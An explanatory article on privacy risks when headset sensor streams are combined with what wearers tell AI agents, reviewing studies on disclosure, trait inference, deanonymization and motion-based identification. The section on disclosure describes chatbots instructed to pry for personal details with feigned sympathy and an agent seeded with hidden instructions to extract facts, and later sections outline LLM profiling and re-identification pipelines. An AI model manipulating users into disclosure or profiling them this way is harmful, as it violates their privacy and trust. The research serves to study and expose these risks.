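# Privacy when a headset's sensor data is combined with what its wearer tells an AI agent

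## What does a headset record while its wearer talks to an AI agent?

A head-mounted display, or headset, shows digital content in front of its wearer's eyes. The term covers virtual reality headsets, which replace the view of the room; mixed reality headsets, which add digital objects to that view; and smart glasses with a small display in the lens. Other smart glasses have a camera, microphones and speakers but no display. Extended reality (XR) is the common name for virtual, augmented and mixed reality. Many of these devices now come with a conversational agent, which is software that converses in speech or writing and usually runs on a large language model. The same device therefore picks up what its wearer says while measuring what their body does. The privacy question is whether the two kinds of data reveal more together than separately, and how much more.

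In one minute of ordinary use, a wearer in a kitchen might ask the agent what to cook and mention in passing that their doctor wants them to eat less salt because of high blood pressure. The agent suggests a soup. The wearer looks along a shelf, picks up a tin and asks whether it will do. The remark about blood pressure is a disclosure, which here means anything a person tells the agent about themselves, on purpose or in passing. Throughout the minute, the headset also collects sensor streams, which are continuous, time-stamped recordings of gaze direction, head motion, location and so on.

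A headset can record far more sensor readings than spoken words. Meta publishes the sampling rates of Aria Gen 2, glasses it builds for researchers rather than consumers. With the general recording settings in Meta's *Project Aria Gen 2 Profiles*, one minute yields 1,800 estimates of gaze direction, 1,800 of hand position, 48,000 readings from each of two motion sensors, 7,680 from a heart sensor, 600 colour images and 60 satellite location fixes. The wearer might speak sixty words in that minute.

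The table lists those rates, in hertz (readings per second), alongside the consumer devices of 2026. Apple's Vision Pro and Samsung's Galaxy XR represent the headsets. The smart-glasses column mostly follows the twelve models compared in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Consumer rates may differ from Aria's, so the figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

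| Signal | Usual rate in Aria Gen 2 | Consumer headsets | Consumer smart glasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | 16,000 Hz | yes | yes |
| Gaze direction | 30 Hz | yes | not listed |
| Pupil size | 30 Hz | visible to the eye cameras | not listed |
| Head motion | 800 Hz | yes | yes |
| Hand position | 30 Hz | yes | gestures, through a wristband on one model |
| Facial movement | none | yes, on Android XR | not listed |
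| Camera images | 10 Hz | yes | yes |
| Room geometry | 30 Hz (mapping cameras) | yes | some models |
| Location | 1 Hz | possible | possible |
| Heart signal | 128 Hz | not listed | not listed |
| Muscle signals | none | not listed | wristband on one model |

For the Vision Pro, Apple lists four eye-tracking cameras, six tracking cameras that face the room, a laser scanner for depth and four motion sensors. Samsung's Galaxy XR has four eye-tracking cameras, six outside cameras that follow the hands, six microphones and a built-in AI agent, Google's Gemini. A camera that films the eye also films the pupil, but an app may never receive a measurement of the pupil's size. Magic Leap, which makes augmented reality headsets, has a separate permission for pupil size, while Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR* lists permissions for eye position and gaze but none for the pupil.

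Smart glasses record less of the body. All twelve models in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues have between three and six microphones, eleven have a camera of known resolution, and half have a display. Only three have what the survey counts as spatial awareness. Meta (2025) ships its Ray-Ban Display glasses with a wristband that reads the muscles' electrical activity at the wrist, so that small hand movements can control the glasses. According to ケータイ Watch's *サムスン、Gemini搭載スマートグラスを12月10日に米国・韓国で発売* (2026), Samsung's first smart glasses go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December 2026. They have cameras, microphones and Gemini but no display.

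For now, the bulkier devices record the fullest set of body signals, but the difference in bulk is shrinking. Meta plans to sell VR Glasses in 2027 that weigh about 100 grams because the processor and battery are in a separate pocket unit, as Horaczek (2026) reported in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*. The wearer controls them by hand and eye tracking, which Bell (2026) tried in *Meta VR Glasses hands-on*.

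Laboratory studies record much more than a headset does on its own. *egoEMOTION* (2025), a dataset on emotion and personality, includes video of participants' eyes, filmed at 90 frames a second by an earlier model of the Aria glasses. It also includes heart activity from a chest belt at 1,024 Hz, skin conductance from finger electrodes at 256 Hz, breathing from a belt at 400 Hz, and video of the face from a webcam. Professional eye trackers run at up to 1,000 Hz, against at most 90 Hz for the Aria glasses, according to *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025). The difference matters when applying a laboratory result to a product. At 30 Hz, readings come 33 milliseconds apart, and the eye can finish a quick jump from one object to another in about that time. The data then show where the eyes rested but little about the jump.

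### From the microphone to the spoken reply

On some smart glasses, a low-power chip detects the wake word while the main processor sleeps. Once active, the agent usually follows the steps outlined in *Embedding Large Language Models into Extended Reality* (Bozkir, Özdel and colleagues, 2024). Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a language model generates an answer from the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud.

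Each link can run in a different place. Aria Gen 2 recognizes speech on the glasses, and a contact microphone in the nosepad separates the wearer's voice from bystanders' voices, according to Meta's *Introducing Aria Gen 2*. The language model is harder to run on the glasses. Bozkir and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a local copy could take up several hundred gigabytes, and Yuan and colleagues found in 2026 that large models that handle both images and text were still too demanding for a processor in a pair of glasses. Glasses therefore send the heavier processing elsewhere. Samsung's rely on a connected Galaxy phone for it, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Samsung’s first Android XR smart glasses finally have a launch window*, while many other glasses use a server.

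Privacy depends partly on what data crosses each link. A transcript includes the remark about blood pressure but omits the tone of voice, the hesitation before the remark and the child talking in the background. A model that accepts sound directly needs no transcript, which reduces delay, but whoever runs the model receives the voice as well as the words.

The agent also needs sensor data to understand some questions. If a wearer looking at a shelf of tins asks "Will this one do?", the agent needs an image of the shelf, or at least a description of it, to work out which tin they mean. Samsung advertises that Galaxy XR wearers can ask Gemini about things they don't recognise. The product therefore relies on a modest combination of speech and sensor data even when nobody uses it for profiling.

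### From the sensor to the app

In Aria Gen 2 glasses, eight infrared lights illuminate each eye and a small infrared camera films it, according to Meta's *Hardware Specification*. Software on the glasses uses the film to record, as numbers, where each eye points, when it blinks and how wide the pupil is. It also uses data from four cameras and two motion sensors to calculate the glasses' position, speed, orientation and rate of turn ten times a second. These numbers are abstracted sensor data, and apps commonly receive them instead of the images.

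On Android XR, the Google system that the Galaxy XR runs, an app with the wearer's permission can receive the position and speed of the hand joints, the direction of gaze, the flat surfaces in the room and a depth map. Android Developers' *Build with supported OpenXR extensions* describes how the app also receives facial expression as a set of weights, one for each basic movement of the face. A half-smile might be a weight of 0.5 for the corners of the mouth. Google classes all these permissions as dangerous, which means that the app must ask for them while it runs. Eye tracking has a coarse level, used to animate an avatar's eyes, and a fine level, which lets the wearer select things by looking at them.

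Abstracting sensor data removes the images but can still reveal the wearer's behaviour. An app that receives only gaze direction cannot determine the wearer's eye colour. If it also has the locations of objects, it can determine that the wearer looked at the salt for two seconds and then looked away.

Raw data mostly stays on the device, with some exceptions. *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows*, by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that devices may send raw sensor data to their manufacturer to improve existing functions, and that app developers or the operators of multiplayer servers may see processed data. The second part of the series adds that apps and other parties may also receive raw data for further processing. FPF describes what the technology allows and did not measure the traffic of particular headsets.

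FPF also describes how microphone audio can substitute for missing camera data. When a headset's cameras cannot see the wearer's mouth, software can estimate its shape from the microphone signal and move the avatar's lips to match.

### Where words and sensor data can meet

Sensor data and speech can first be combined on the headset itself, where the operating system runs the microphones and eye cameras on one clock. For example, a dataset that Meta released from Aria Gen 2 contains eight channels of audio, eye video, motion, satellite position, heart signal and traces of nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, along with the output of an algorithm that marks who spoke when. Anyone with such a file can find out where the wearer was looking when a particular word was spoken.

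An app can combine what the wearer says with where they look if the wearer grants it access to both the microphone and eye tracking. If the app calls an outside language model to produce the agent's replies, its developer decides what goes into the prompt. The developer can easily add a line such as "the user has looked at the tinned soup for four seconds", which could well make the answer better.

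Conversation logs and sensor data can also end up together in the maker's cloud, if both arrive there under one account. They can also be combined at the model provider, which receives the wearer's words along with any image or sensor reading that the app attaches. Sometimes the maker and the provider are the same company. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, Meta's glasses use Meta AI and Xiaomi's use Xiaomi's own MiMo model, while RayNeo's use Alibaba's Qwen. What each company receives and keeps depends on its design and policies.

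Combining a conversation with headset data produces a record of what a person disclosed and what the sensors captured around that time, stored under one identifier or at least linkable to one person. Records can be linkable without sharing an identifier. Suppose one database holds a conversation that began at 18:02:11, and another holds a gaze log with no name attached that began in the same second on the same model of headset. Someone with access to both could guess that they came from the same person, and a few more such matches would make that nearly certain.

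### Identification, inference, fusion and two scores

Researchers who study what data reveals usually test either identification or attribute inference. Identification means working out which person a recording belongs to. Given labelled head-motion recordings from 100 people, a program that guessed at random which of them made a new recording would be right about 1% of the time, so 60% accuracy would be a strong result. Attribute inference means predicting a trait that the person did not state, and it can do harm even when the prediction is wrong. For example, a classifier may predict that a wearer is over 65 because they reach slowly and use large text, even if they never mention their age.

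Fusion means using two or more kinds of data to make one prediction. A developer can merge the inputs by giving a single model both the transcript and the gaze data, so it can learn that a certain phrase matters only when it coincides with a certain eye movement. The developer can also merge the predictions of separate models. If one model estimates a 0.6 chance that the wearer is stressed based on their words, and another estimates 0.8 based on their heart rate, a plain average gives 0.7. Averaging is simpler, but it cannot detect a pattern that exists only in the combination of words and gaze.

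To say how good a classifier is, most people would count the share of correct answers. That misleads when a trait is rare. Suppose 10 of 100 wearers have some condition, and a classifier flags 12 people, 6 of them rightly. It has raised 6 false alarms and missed 4 cases, so it is right about 90 people in 100. A classifier that flags nobody is also right about 90. The F1 score separates the two. It runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against missed cases:

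F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + missed cases)

The first classifier has an F1 of 12 / 22, or about 0.55, and the idle one has an F1 of 0. But F1 can also mislead. If half of the 100 people have the condition, a classifier that flags everyone scores 100 / 150, or about 0.67. Whether an F1 of 0.67 means much therefore depends on how common the condition was among the people tested.

The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this because it depends only on ranking. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random person with the trait a higher score than a random person without it. If two people with the trait score 0.9 and 0.4, and three people without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six such pairs. The person with the trait scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

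With either score, the fair way to measure what combining sources adds is to subtract the better single source's score from the combined score. If words alone reach an AUC of 0.70, sensors alone 0.75 and both together 0.80, combining them adds 0.05.

### The 2024 hypothesis

The worry about combining a headset's sensor data with what its wearer tells an AI agent comes from a paper that mostly favours the technology. Bozkir and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich presented it at a conference on conversational interfaces in July 2024. They argued for using language models in place of scripted characters in virtual worlds. A training program with scripted characters needs separate scripts for novices and experts, but a language model can serve both if the prompt gives the learner's level. They expected characters that use language models to suit more people and hold their attention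 longer.

The privacy argument is that wearers who find the AI characters engaging will spend more time with them and tell them more, including sensitive things. The headset already tracks wearers' eyes and hands, and combining this data with the extra disclosures would likely lead to new privacy invasions.

It is unclear how firmly the authors held this view, because their wording varies. They "speculate" in the abstract that the combination "might lead to" such invasions, write in the introduction that it "will cause" them, and elsewhere treat the matter as an open question. The cautious wording fits best, since they ran no experiment. They could cite earlier findings that human-like chatbots draw out more sensitive disclosures, though nobody had shown this in XR, and studies in which eye movements distinguished groups of people. They called for user studies and measurements to find out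 whether new leaks occur, what wearers think about them and, if the leaks are real, how to prevent them. Bozkir and Kasneci examined attitudes in a 2025 survey.

The paper also leaves open what would make an invasion "novel". It could mean that the two kinds of data together support a prediction that neither supports alone, or that they support the same predictions with fewer errors, which is a weaker claim and easier to test. The argument also has parts that could be true separately. Combining the data could be revealing even if agents in headsets draw out no more than a chatbot on a phone does, since people already tell chatbots a lot. Or wearers might disclose far more and the sensors add little, because a heart sensor reveals less about someone who has already told the agent about their high blood pressure.

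## What can be learned from the conversation alone?

The wearer told the agent directly about their high blood pressure. A language model could still have guessed the condition if they had said only that their doctor wanted less salt in their food. Even if they hadn't mentioned a doctor, a recording of them asking for a recipe would carry clues to their age, sex and accent, and perhaps to an illness. Researchers have measured all of this in chat logs, forum posts and sound recordings. None of the studies below used headsets, so applying their numbers to a wearer who talks to an agent is an inference.

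### What people tell a chatbot

People mostly tell chatbots sensitive things because they want a better answer. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 users and read 200 ChatGPT conversations that other people had shared through a browser extension. Interviewees gave their weight and height to get a diet plan, and their diagnoses to get medical advice. One who was revising a résumé reasoned that ChatGPT could not help without the private details in it.

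Other reasons had less to do with the task. Nine of the 19 felt that their data was already on social media or in official databases, so one more disclosure hardly mattered. Six treated the chatbot as a friend or therapist. One of them told it that he missed his dead brother, and he shared many memories as it kept asking about his brother.

Fifteen of these 19 users had at some point left out or disguised details before sending a message. But they expected this to make the answers less useful, and sometimes it did. One man withheld his family's finances, got generic advice and gave up. A student in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) was relieved that redacting a prompt had not changed the answer, because they did not want to lose accuracy just to protect their own information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) cites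 earlier research in which even privacy-conscious people often disclosed sensitive matters indirectly. Withholding details is probably even harder in speech, because a speaker can't delete a name before the agent receives it, as someone typing can.

Zhang and colleagues chose conversations because they were rich in personal details, so their sample cannot show how common disclosure is. Researchers can measure that from complete chat histories, which several teams have now persuaded users to donate. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. They found personal data in 35% of conversations and in 22% of exchanges (one message and its reply). Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24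 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

The gap between 22% and 34.5% may come from differences in how the two teams labelled the data rather than differences between the people studied. Karnam and colleagues used the definitions in European data protection law, while Zaman and Garimella used twenty categories that include habits and moods. Both teams also used a language model to do the labelling. Karnam and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the model's labels for personal data were right 79% of the time.

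People mostly tell a chatbot personal facts as background to a request, as happened with the blood pressure, and seldom introduce themselves. In the messages that Zaman and Garimella flagged, 25% of the disclosures concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% mood or personality. Only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied the same donors and found personal health data, including diet, exercise and sleep habits, in 21% of 179,057 conversations. They rated 3.6% of the conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk, for instance because a conversation combined a stigmatized condition with a precise location. Conversations about mental health reveal much more personal information. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports an average of nine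 disclosed attributes in each real conversation.

A passing remark can also outlast the conversation. ChatGPT's memory carries facts about the user from one chat to the next, and Zaman and Hoque found that it saved over 95% of entries without a request from the user. (They searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed requests worded differently.) It also tended to record temporary symptoms as lasting diagnoses, so the stored profile can contain a condition that the person never claimed to have.

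### Do people tell more to an agent that seems human?

Bozkir and colleagues expected people to disclose more to lifelike characters. The donated histories in the study by Karnam and colleagues offer some indirect evidence, because some of the 300 users talked to ChatGPT aloud. Users treated it as a companion, rather than an assistant or adviser, in 35.2% of spoken exchanges and 13.7% of other exchanges. Over 35% of the exchanges in which they treated it as a companion contained personal data, compared with 18–20% when they treated it as an assistant or adviser.

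The two findings imply a smaller effect than they seem to. If the disclosure rates for each role were the same in speech and in writing, about 25% of spoken exchanges would contain personal data, compared with 21% of the rest. The findings also don't show that speaking causes disclosure, since people may switch to voice when they already want company. In another result, users disclosed personal data in 26% of exchanges when ChatGPT wrote in a human-like way, with sympathy or talk of its own feelings, and in 20% when it did not. But its sympathy may have been a response to a sad story the user had already told. Neither comparison involved an agent with a face or a body.

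A randomized trial gives firmer evidence about an agent's manner. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) assigned 502 people to chat in writing with one of twelve chatbots, which combined four sets of instructions with three language models. The ordinary version had default instructions. The direct version was told to ask for personal details at every turn, and the "user-benefit" version was told to answer the person's question before asking. The reciprocal version also answered before asking, and it added sympathy, short stories about other people's similar experiences and assurances of confidentiality. Software then counted the personal details in each dialogue.

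All three prying versions of the chatbot drew out significantly more personal information than the ordinary one. The direct and user-benefit versions collected the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal version came third. Over 90% of the people who talked to a prying chatbot disclosed something. When the researchers instead offered a form to fill in before the chat, in return for a more personal conversation, only 24% of people did.

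However, the counts make the pushier versions look more effective than they were, because they include lies. One participant wrote, "My name is Josh (fictitious for safety reasons)". The researchers could confirm false details from 40 people, of whom 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit version and only 4 to the reciprocal one. Participants also saw the reciprocal version as less of a privacy risk than the other two, and trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot. In the abstract, the researchers call such social strategies the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes raising little suspicion as well as collecting many details.

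For headsets, the trial suggests that how much personal information an agent collects depends more on whether it asks than on how warm it is. The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details. The other three asked for them about equally often, and the warmest of the three collected the least. However, the trial didn't include a warm chatbot that asked for no personal details, which would be needed to test the 2024 hypothesis.

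Commercial chatbots already ask users many questions. Karnam and colleagues found that users took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions or questions in about 11% of conversations before OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, and in almost half afterwards. About 60% of the conversations in which users took one up contained personal data, compared with 40% of those in which they only declined. *Power of Words* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes an agent on a public platform with hidden instructions to obtain particular facts. The attacker varies the agent's approach so that users don't become suspicious and lie. On a headset, sensors could also record the wearer's reaction to such an agent's questions.

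### How a model deduces what nobody said

Suppose a wearer says, "The mountain was out this morning, but the ferry ran late and I nearly missed teaching second period. Can you suggest a breakfast? No grapefruit, though." These remarks may hint at where the wearer lives, what they earn and what illness they have, even though they mentioned none of these directly.

A model can infer the wearer's home town from mentions of "the mountain" and a ferry commute. People around Seattle say that "the mountain is out" when they can see Mount Rainier, and the ferry points to one of a few towns across Puget Sound. "Teaching second period" suggests a secondary school teacher, whose income can be estimated from the pay scales that school districts publish. A remark about grapefruit can hint at a health condition, because grapefruit interferes with several common medicines, including some that lower cholesterol.

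Successive clues can turn a weak guess about the wearer into a fairly strong one within a month, even if the wearer never says anything they would call private. Suppose that one adult in ten takes a medicine that clashes with grapefruit, and that these people rule out grapefruit 20 times as often as everyone else. The odds that the wearer takes one start at 1 to 9. After the wearer rules out grapefruit, the odds are 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. If people on such medicines also ask about sore muscles twice as often as others, and the two habits are otherwise unrelated, a question about sore muscles the following week raises the odds to 40 to 9, or 82%.

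A language model need not do this arithmetic explicitly, because it has learned from its training text which remarks tend to go with which people and places. Anyone with a transcript can ask it to list the clues and make its best guess. Staab and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 by showing that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from online posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) points out in discussing that work that the models don't need to notice more than a skilled investigator would, because they make the investigation cheap enough to run on everyone.

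Zaman and Garimella had a language model go through the chat histories of 1,057 donors and remove every message in which the donor stated an age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then asked the same model to infer each donor's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. They scored it with a weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each group in proportion to the group's size.

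The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for giving everyone the most common answer. When the model got country or gender right, it usually needed only the first 5% of the person's history, or roughly twenty messages for a typical donor.

The country score is the least surprising, because the model could identify many Brazilians by their Portuguese. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers had also removed place names. The model's errors followed stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign of a man and modern interests as a sign of youth, so it recognized only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It placed about half of the Pakistanis in other countries, often the United States or Britain, partly because they wrote fluent English. A woman who asks her glasses about Linux may therefore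 be wrongly profiled as a man, even though her actual gender stays private.

The researchers also tested other traits for 212 of the Indian donors. The model scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for monthly income and 0.52 for voting preference. The same people's YouTube searches revealed more about religion (0.83), and their Google searches revealed more about income (0.62). A chat history seems about as revealing as a search history, though each is better for some traits. The researchers did not test health, the trait in the grapefruit example. They used Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and more recent models may well do better.

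### From a transcript to a name

A list of inferred traits can be enough to identify a person. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and account handles, summarized each person's posts and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), misidentified 25 and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these users were easier to find than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide.

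The same team also tested its agent on conversations with an AI, using partly redacted transcripts that Anthropic had published of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about how they used AI in their work. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about past research. It offered 11 names, and the researchers judged 9 to be right, though they had no list of answers to check against. Scientists who describe published research are unusually easy to identify, and someone asking about an everyday topic such as cooking would be much harder to find.

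To search many accounts, the researchers used a procedure that needs less computation. A language model summarizes what each account reveals about its owner. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and picks the 100 accounts closest to the target. Another model compares these candidates in detail, picks one and assigns the match a confidence score. The attacker ignores matches that score below a chosen threshold. The researchers tested the procedure by searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the threshold set so that 99% of the accepted matches were correct, it found 45% of the right accounts. An older method, which compares fixed attributes such as employer and city, found 0.1%.

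The more people say, the easier they are to match. In another test, the researchers split the posts of each Reddit user who discussed films into two sets, then tried to match the sets that came from the same person. With 90% of answers correct, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who talks to a headset every day for a year will probably resemble the second group.

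### What the voice adds

If the agent's operator keeps the audio, a model can also use how the wearer sounds. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) began by giving public recordings to models that accept sound directly and asking simple questions, such as how old the speaker was. One of the models, Qwen2-Audio, got the age right 68% of the time, against 17% for random guessing. It scored 98% on sex (50% for guessing), 40% on accent (5%), 49% on recordings of patients with six diseases (11%), and 91% on recordings of 24 speakers expressing eight emotions (11%). These results suggest that voice could help a profiler, but some of the public recordings may have been in the model's training data, and an emotion performed for a dataset is easier to hear than a mood.

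For the main experiment, which covered twelve traits, the researchers assembled 80 profiles, each with at least six audio clips of speech or background sound. They combined two kinds of model because the audio models reasoned poorly and the models that reasoned well could not process audio. A language model prompts the audio model with what to look for in a clip, and the audio model makes a guess. The language model then sends it short questions about the evidence, to be answered "true", "false" or "uncertain", and decides whether the guess is reasonable. If not, the audio model guesses again. Finally, the language model merges the guesses from all the clips.

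This pair of models averaged 86.7 out of 100. The best language model working from text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 69.6 with a transcript and a written description of the sounds, such as the clinking of dishes. The comparison is reasonable because the pair also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its reasoning, although some of the gain may come from the extra questioning rather than the sound.

| Trait | Transcript and description of sounds | With the audio itself | Gain |
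| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accent | 23.4 | 78.8 | 55.4 |
| Health condition | 45.4 | 97.8 | 52.4 |
| Sex | 73.4 | 100 | 26.6 |
| Marital status | 79.1 | 95.7 | 16.6 |
| Age | 79.5 | 92.3 | 12.8 |
| Personality | 67.3 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| Occupation | 76.9 | 82.9 | 6.0 |
| Income | 83.5 | 87.5 | 4.0 |
| Education | 82.7 | 86.7 | 4.0 |

Sound improved the guesses most for accent and health, and very little for income and education, which the text already revealed. The scores for age and income reflect how close the guess was. For accent, personality and occupation, another language model graded how similar the guess was to the truth.

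The high scores are also partly due to how the researchers made the profiles. They invented all 80 people by combining real voices with randomly chosen traits and adding clips that experts had picked because they suggested those traits. Ordinary speech contains far fewer such clues. The near-perfect health score is especially doubtful because the patients' recordings came from specialized medical datasets, and a model might have recognized the recording conditions rather than the disease. The pair of models also beat its rivals on 40 characters from recent television dramas. Those clips were not picked to suggest a trait, but actors and scriptwriters have reasons to make a character's age, class and temperament easy to hear.

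Fifty people tried the same task on three of the 80 profiles, with help from search engines and language models. They averaged 67.3 and took about 35 minutes, while the models averaged 89.8 in about 8 minutes. Three profiles are too few to say how much better the models are. The people did as well as the models at inferring sex and nearly as well at inferring social class, but much worse on accent, habits and personality.

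## What can be learned from the sensor streams alone?

If the wearer in the kitchen never spoke, the headset would still record how they turned their head, how high they reached for the tin and where they looked. Most research on such recordings is about identifying the wearer. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 papers that test ways of extracting private information from head, hand, eye, face and body movement in extended reality. Recognizing people is the aim in 49 of them, inferring traits such as age or gender in 8, and inferring something about health in 8.

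### How movement identifies a person

Motion data reveal the shape of a wearer's body and their habits of movement. The height of the headset above the floor shows roughly how tall the wearer is, and the furthest reach of the hands shows arm length. The habits include how fast someone swings an arm and how far they tilt their head as they turn.

The best-known demonstration comes from Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players cut flying blocks with two virtual swords. Many players post recordings of their head and hand movements on a public leaderboard so that others can check their scores. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, obtained 2.7 million of these recordings from 55,541 players. For the second before and the second after each cut, they calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of the position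 and angle of the head and hands. Adding 22 facts about the block and the cut gave 232 numbers per cut. They trained a classifier on about five minutes of play per person, then tested whether it could identify who had made recordings in other sessions.

The classifier picked the right player out of 55,541 in 94% of cases when given 100 seconds of movement, 73% when given 10 seconds, and 48% when given 2 seconds. A random guess would be right about 0.002% of the time.

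The classifier identified players partly by their height and reach. The eight most useful numbers all reflect height or reach, and together they carry about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people (2¹² = 4,096). Telling apart 55,541 people takes almost 16 bits, so the classifier also had to use habits of movement. In the full model, body measurements supplied 22.9% of the information and movement supplied 73.9%. Players with at least 100 recordings were the easiest to identify, with over 99.5% accuracy, probably because practice makes movements more regular.

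Beat Saber is a favourable case for an attacker because players make the same few movements thousands of times, and the classifier was given the block that each movement was a response to. Movements in cooking are less repetitive and usually come without a record of what prompted them.

### How long the signature lasts, and whether it carries across apps

University classes held in virtual reality, where students mostly discussed and built things in groups, are a closer match to talking with an agent. *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (Miller, Nair and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 183 people from up to eight weekly sessions of these classes. The study trained a model to identify people in one week's recordings and tested it on another week's. The chance that the model ranked the true person above a random other person, a version of the AUC, was about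 0.86 when the sessions were one week apart and 0.74 when they were seven weeks apart.

In the same study, accuracy depended on the amount and age of the data. After training on the first six weeks, the model identified 78% of people from the last two sessions combined, about 50 minutes of data, but 49% from five minutes. When the training and test data came from the same session, five minutes was enough to identify 72%. An experiment that collects all its data in one day therefore overstates how well someone with a month-old recording could identify people.

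Other research also finds that the signature fades. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026) cites a 2023 field study in which accuracy fell from 86% to 71% over time. *Behavioral Biometrics for Automatic Detection of User Familiarity in VR* (2025) cites an eight-week study in which people's changing behaviour weakened recognition. But fading gives little protection against a company that receives new recordings every week and can retrain its model. Miller and colleagues also found that short samples from several sessions identify people better than longer samples from fewer sessions, so an app that someone opens briefly every day collects data well suited to identifying them.

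Recognizing someone in a different app is much harder. In *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) recorded 49 people in two rhythm games, two shooting games and a conversation in a virtual room. They trained a model to turn each stretch of movement into a list of numbers, so that movements by the same person produce similar lists. To test it on 17 people who were not in the training data, they compared new recordings with labelled ones.

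| Labelled and new recordings | Short stretch of movement | Ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the same app | 83.1% | 100% |
| From different apps | 18.0% | 30.8% |
| Random guess | about 6% | about 6% |

The model did best across apps when it compared the two shooting games, where it identified more than half of the people from ten minutes of movement. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* reports that this research achieved 78.5% accuracy across apps. But that figure comes from a test in which the labelled recordings included some from the same app as the new recordings.

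Participants used all five apps in one visit, so their signatures had no time to fade, which would make them easier to identify. But the researchers also made identification harder by removing the headset's position and keeping only changes in movement, which hid the wearer's height. Miller and colleagues did much the same. An attacker has no reason to discard height, which is one of the few things about a person that stays the same from a sword game to a conversation, so the true risk across apps may be higher than 18% or 31% suggests. In 2025 the team called the threat "moderate at best". In the journal version of the paper, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) still describe the current risk as limited but expect it to grow rapidly as models improve.

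A headset's maker can identify wearers by their movements more easily than an outside attacker can, because it can collect labelled recordings from every app. The maker also usually knows whose account is in use, so identification from movement matters more when several people share a headset, someone opens a second account to stay anonymous, or a company passes on recordings without names.

### VR ProfiLens

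In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) tried to infer traits such as anxiety and fear of heights from the abstracted sensor data that apps receive. Knowing that two recordings came from the same person does not reveal such traits.

The researchers assume that the attacker is an app's developer, or another company with the same access, such as the maker of a game engine. The attacker first collects sensor data from people whose traits are known and trains a model for each trait. It then applies the models to new users who have shared only sensor data. One version of the attack uses a single kind of sensor data, and another uses several. The researchers consider possible uses of the results, including targeted advertising, impersonation, harassment and an advert that makes someone with a fear of heights feel that they are falling from a building.

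In the experiment, 20 people aged 20 to 40 used ten popular apps on a Meta Quest Pro, a virtual reality headset with eye and face tracking. The apps included social spaces, flight simulators, a rhythm game and archery. Each person provided five to six minutes of data per app from each of four sensor groups: body motion (head and controllers), gaze, hand joints and facial expression. They also answered a survey covering 48 traits. The researchers kept 29 of these, dropping traits that few people reported, that overlapped with others or that did not vary within the group (all 20 had graduate-level education, for example).

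The researchers cut the recordings into one-second pieces and summarized each piece with the same five statistics as in the Beat Saber study. They trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until everyone had been in a test. If the same person appeared in both training and testing, a model could identify them by their movements and output the age given for them in the training data.

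The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100, as in the paper. Each range covers seven kinds of app. Jarin and colleagues give no chance baseline, so the second column, calculated from the survey counts, shows what a program would score by predicting the more common answer for everyone.

| Trait and participants' answers | Same answer for everyone | Body motion | Facial expression | Hand joints | Gaze |
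| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender (11 men, 9 women) | 71 | 65–94 | 65–78 | 61–87 | 55–66 |
| Felt stress (13 yes, 4 no) | 87 | 81–90 | 82–94 | 72–90 | 46–69 |
| Organized (16 yes, 4 no) | 89 | 70–95 | 76–97 | 67–90 | 48–66 |
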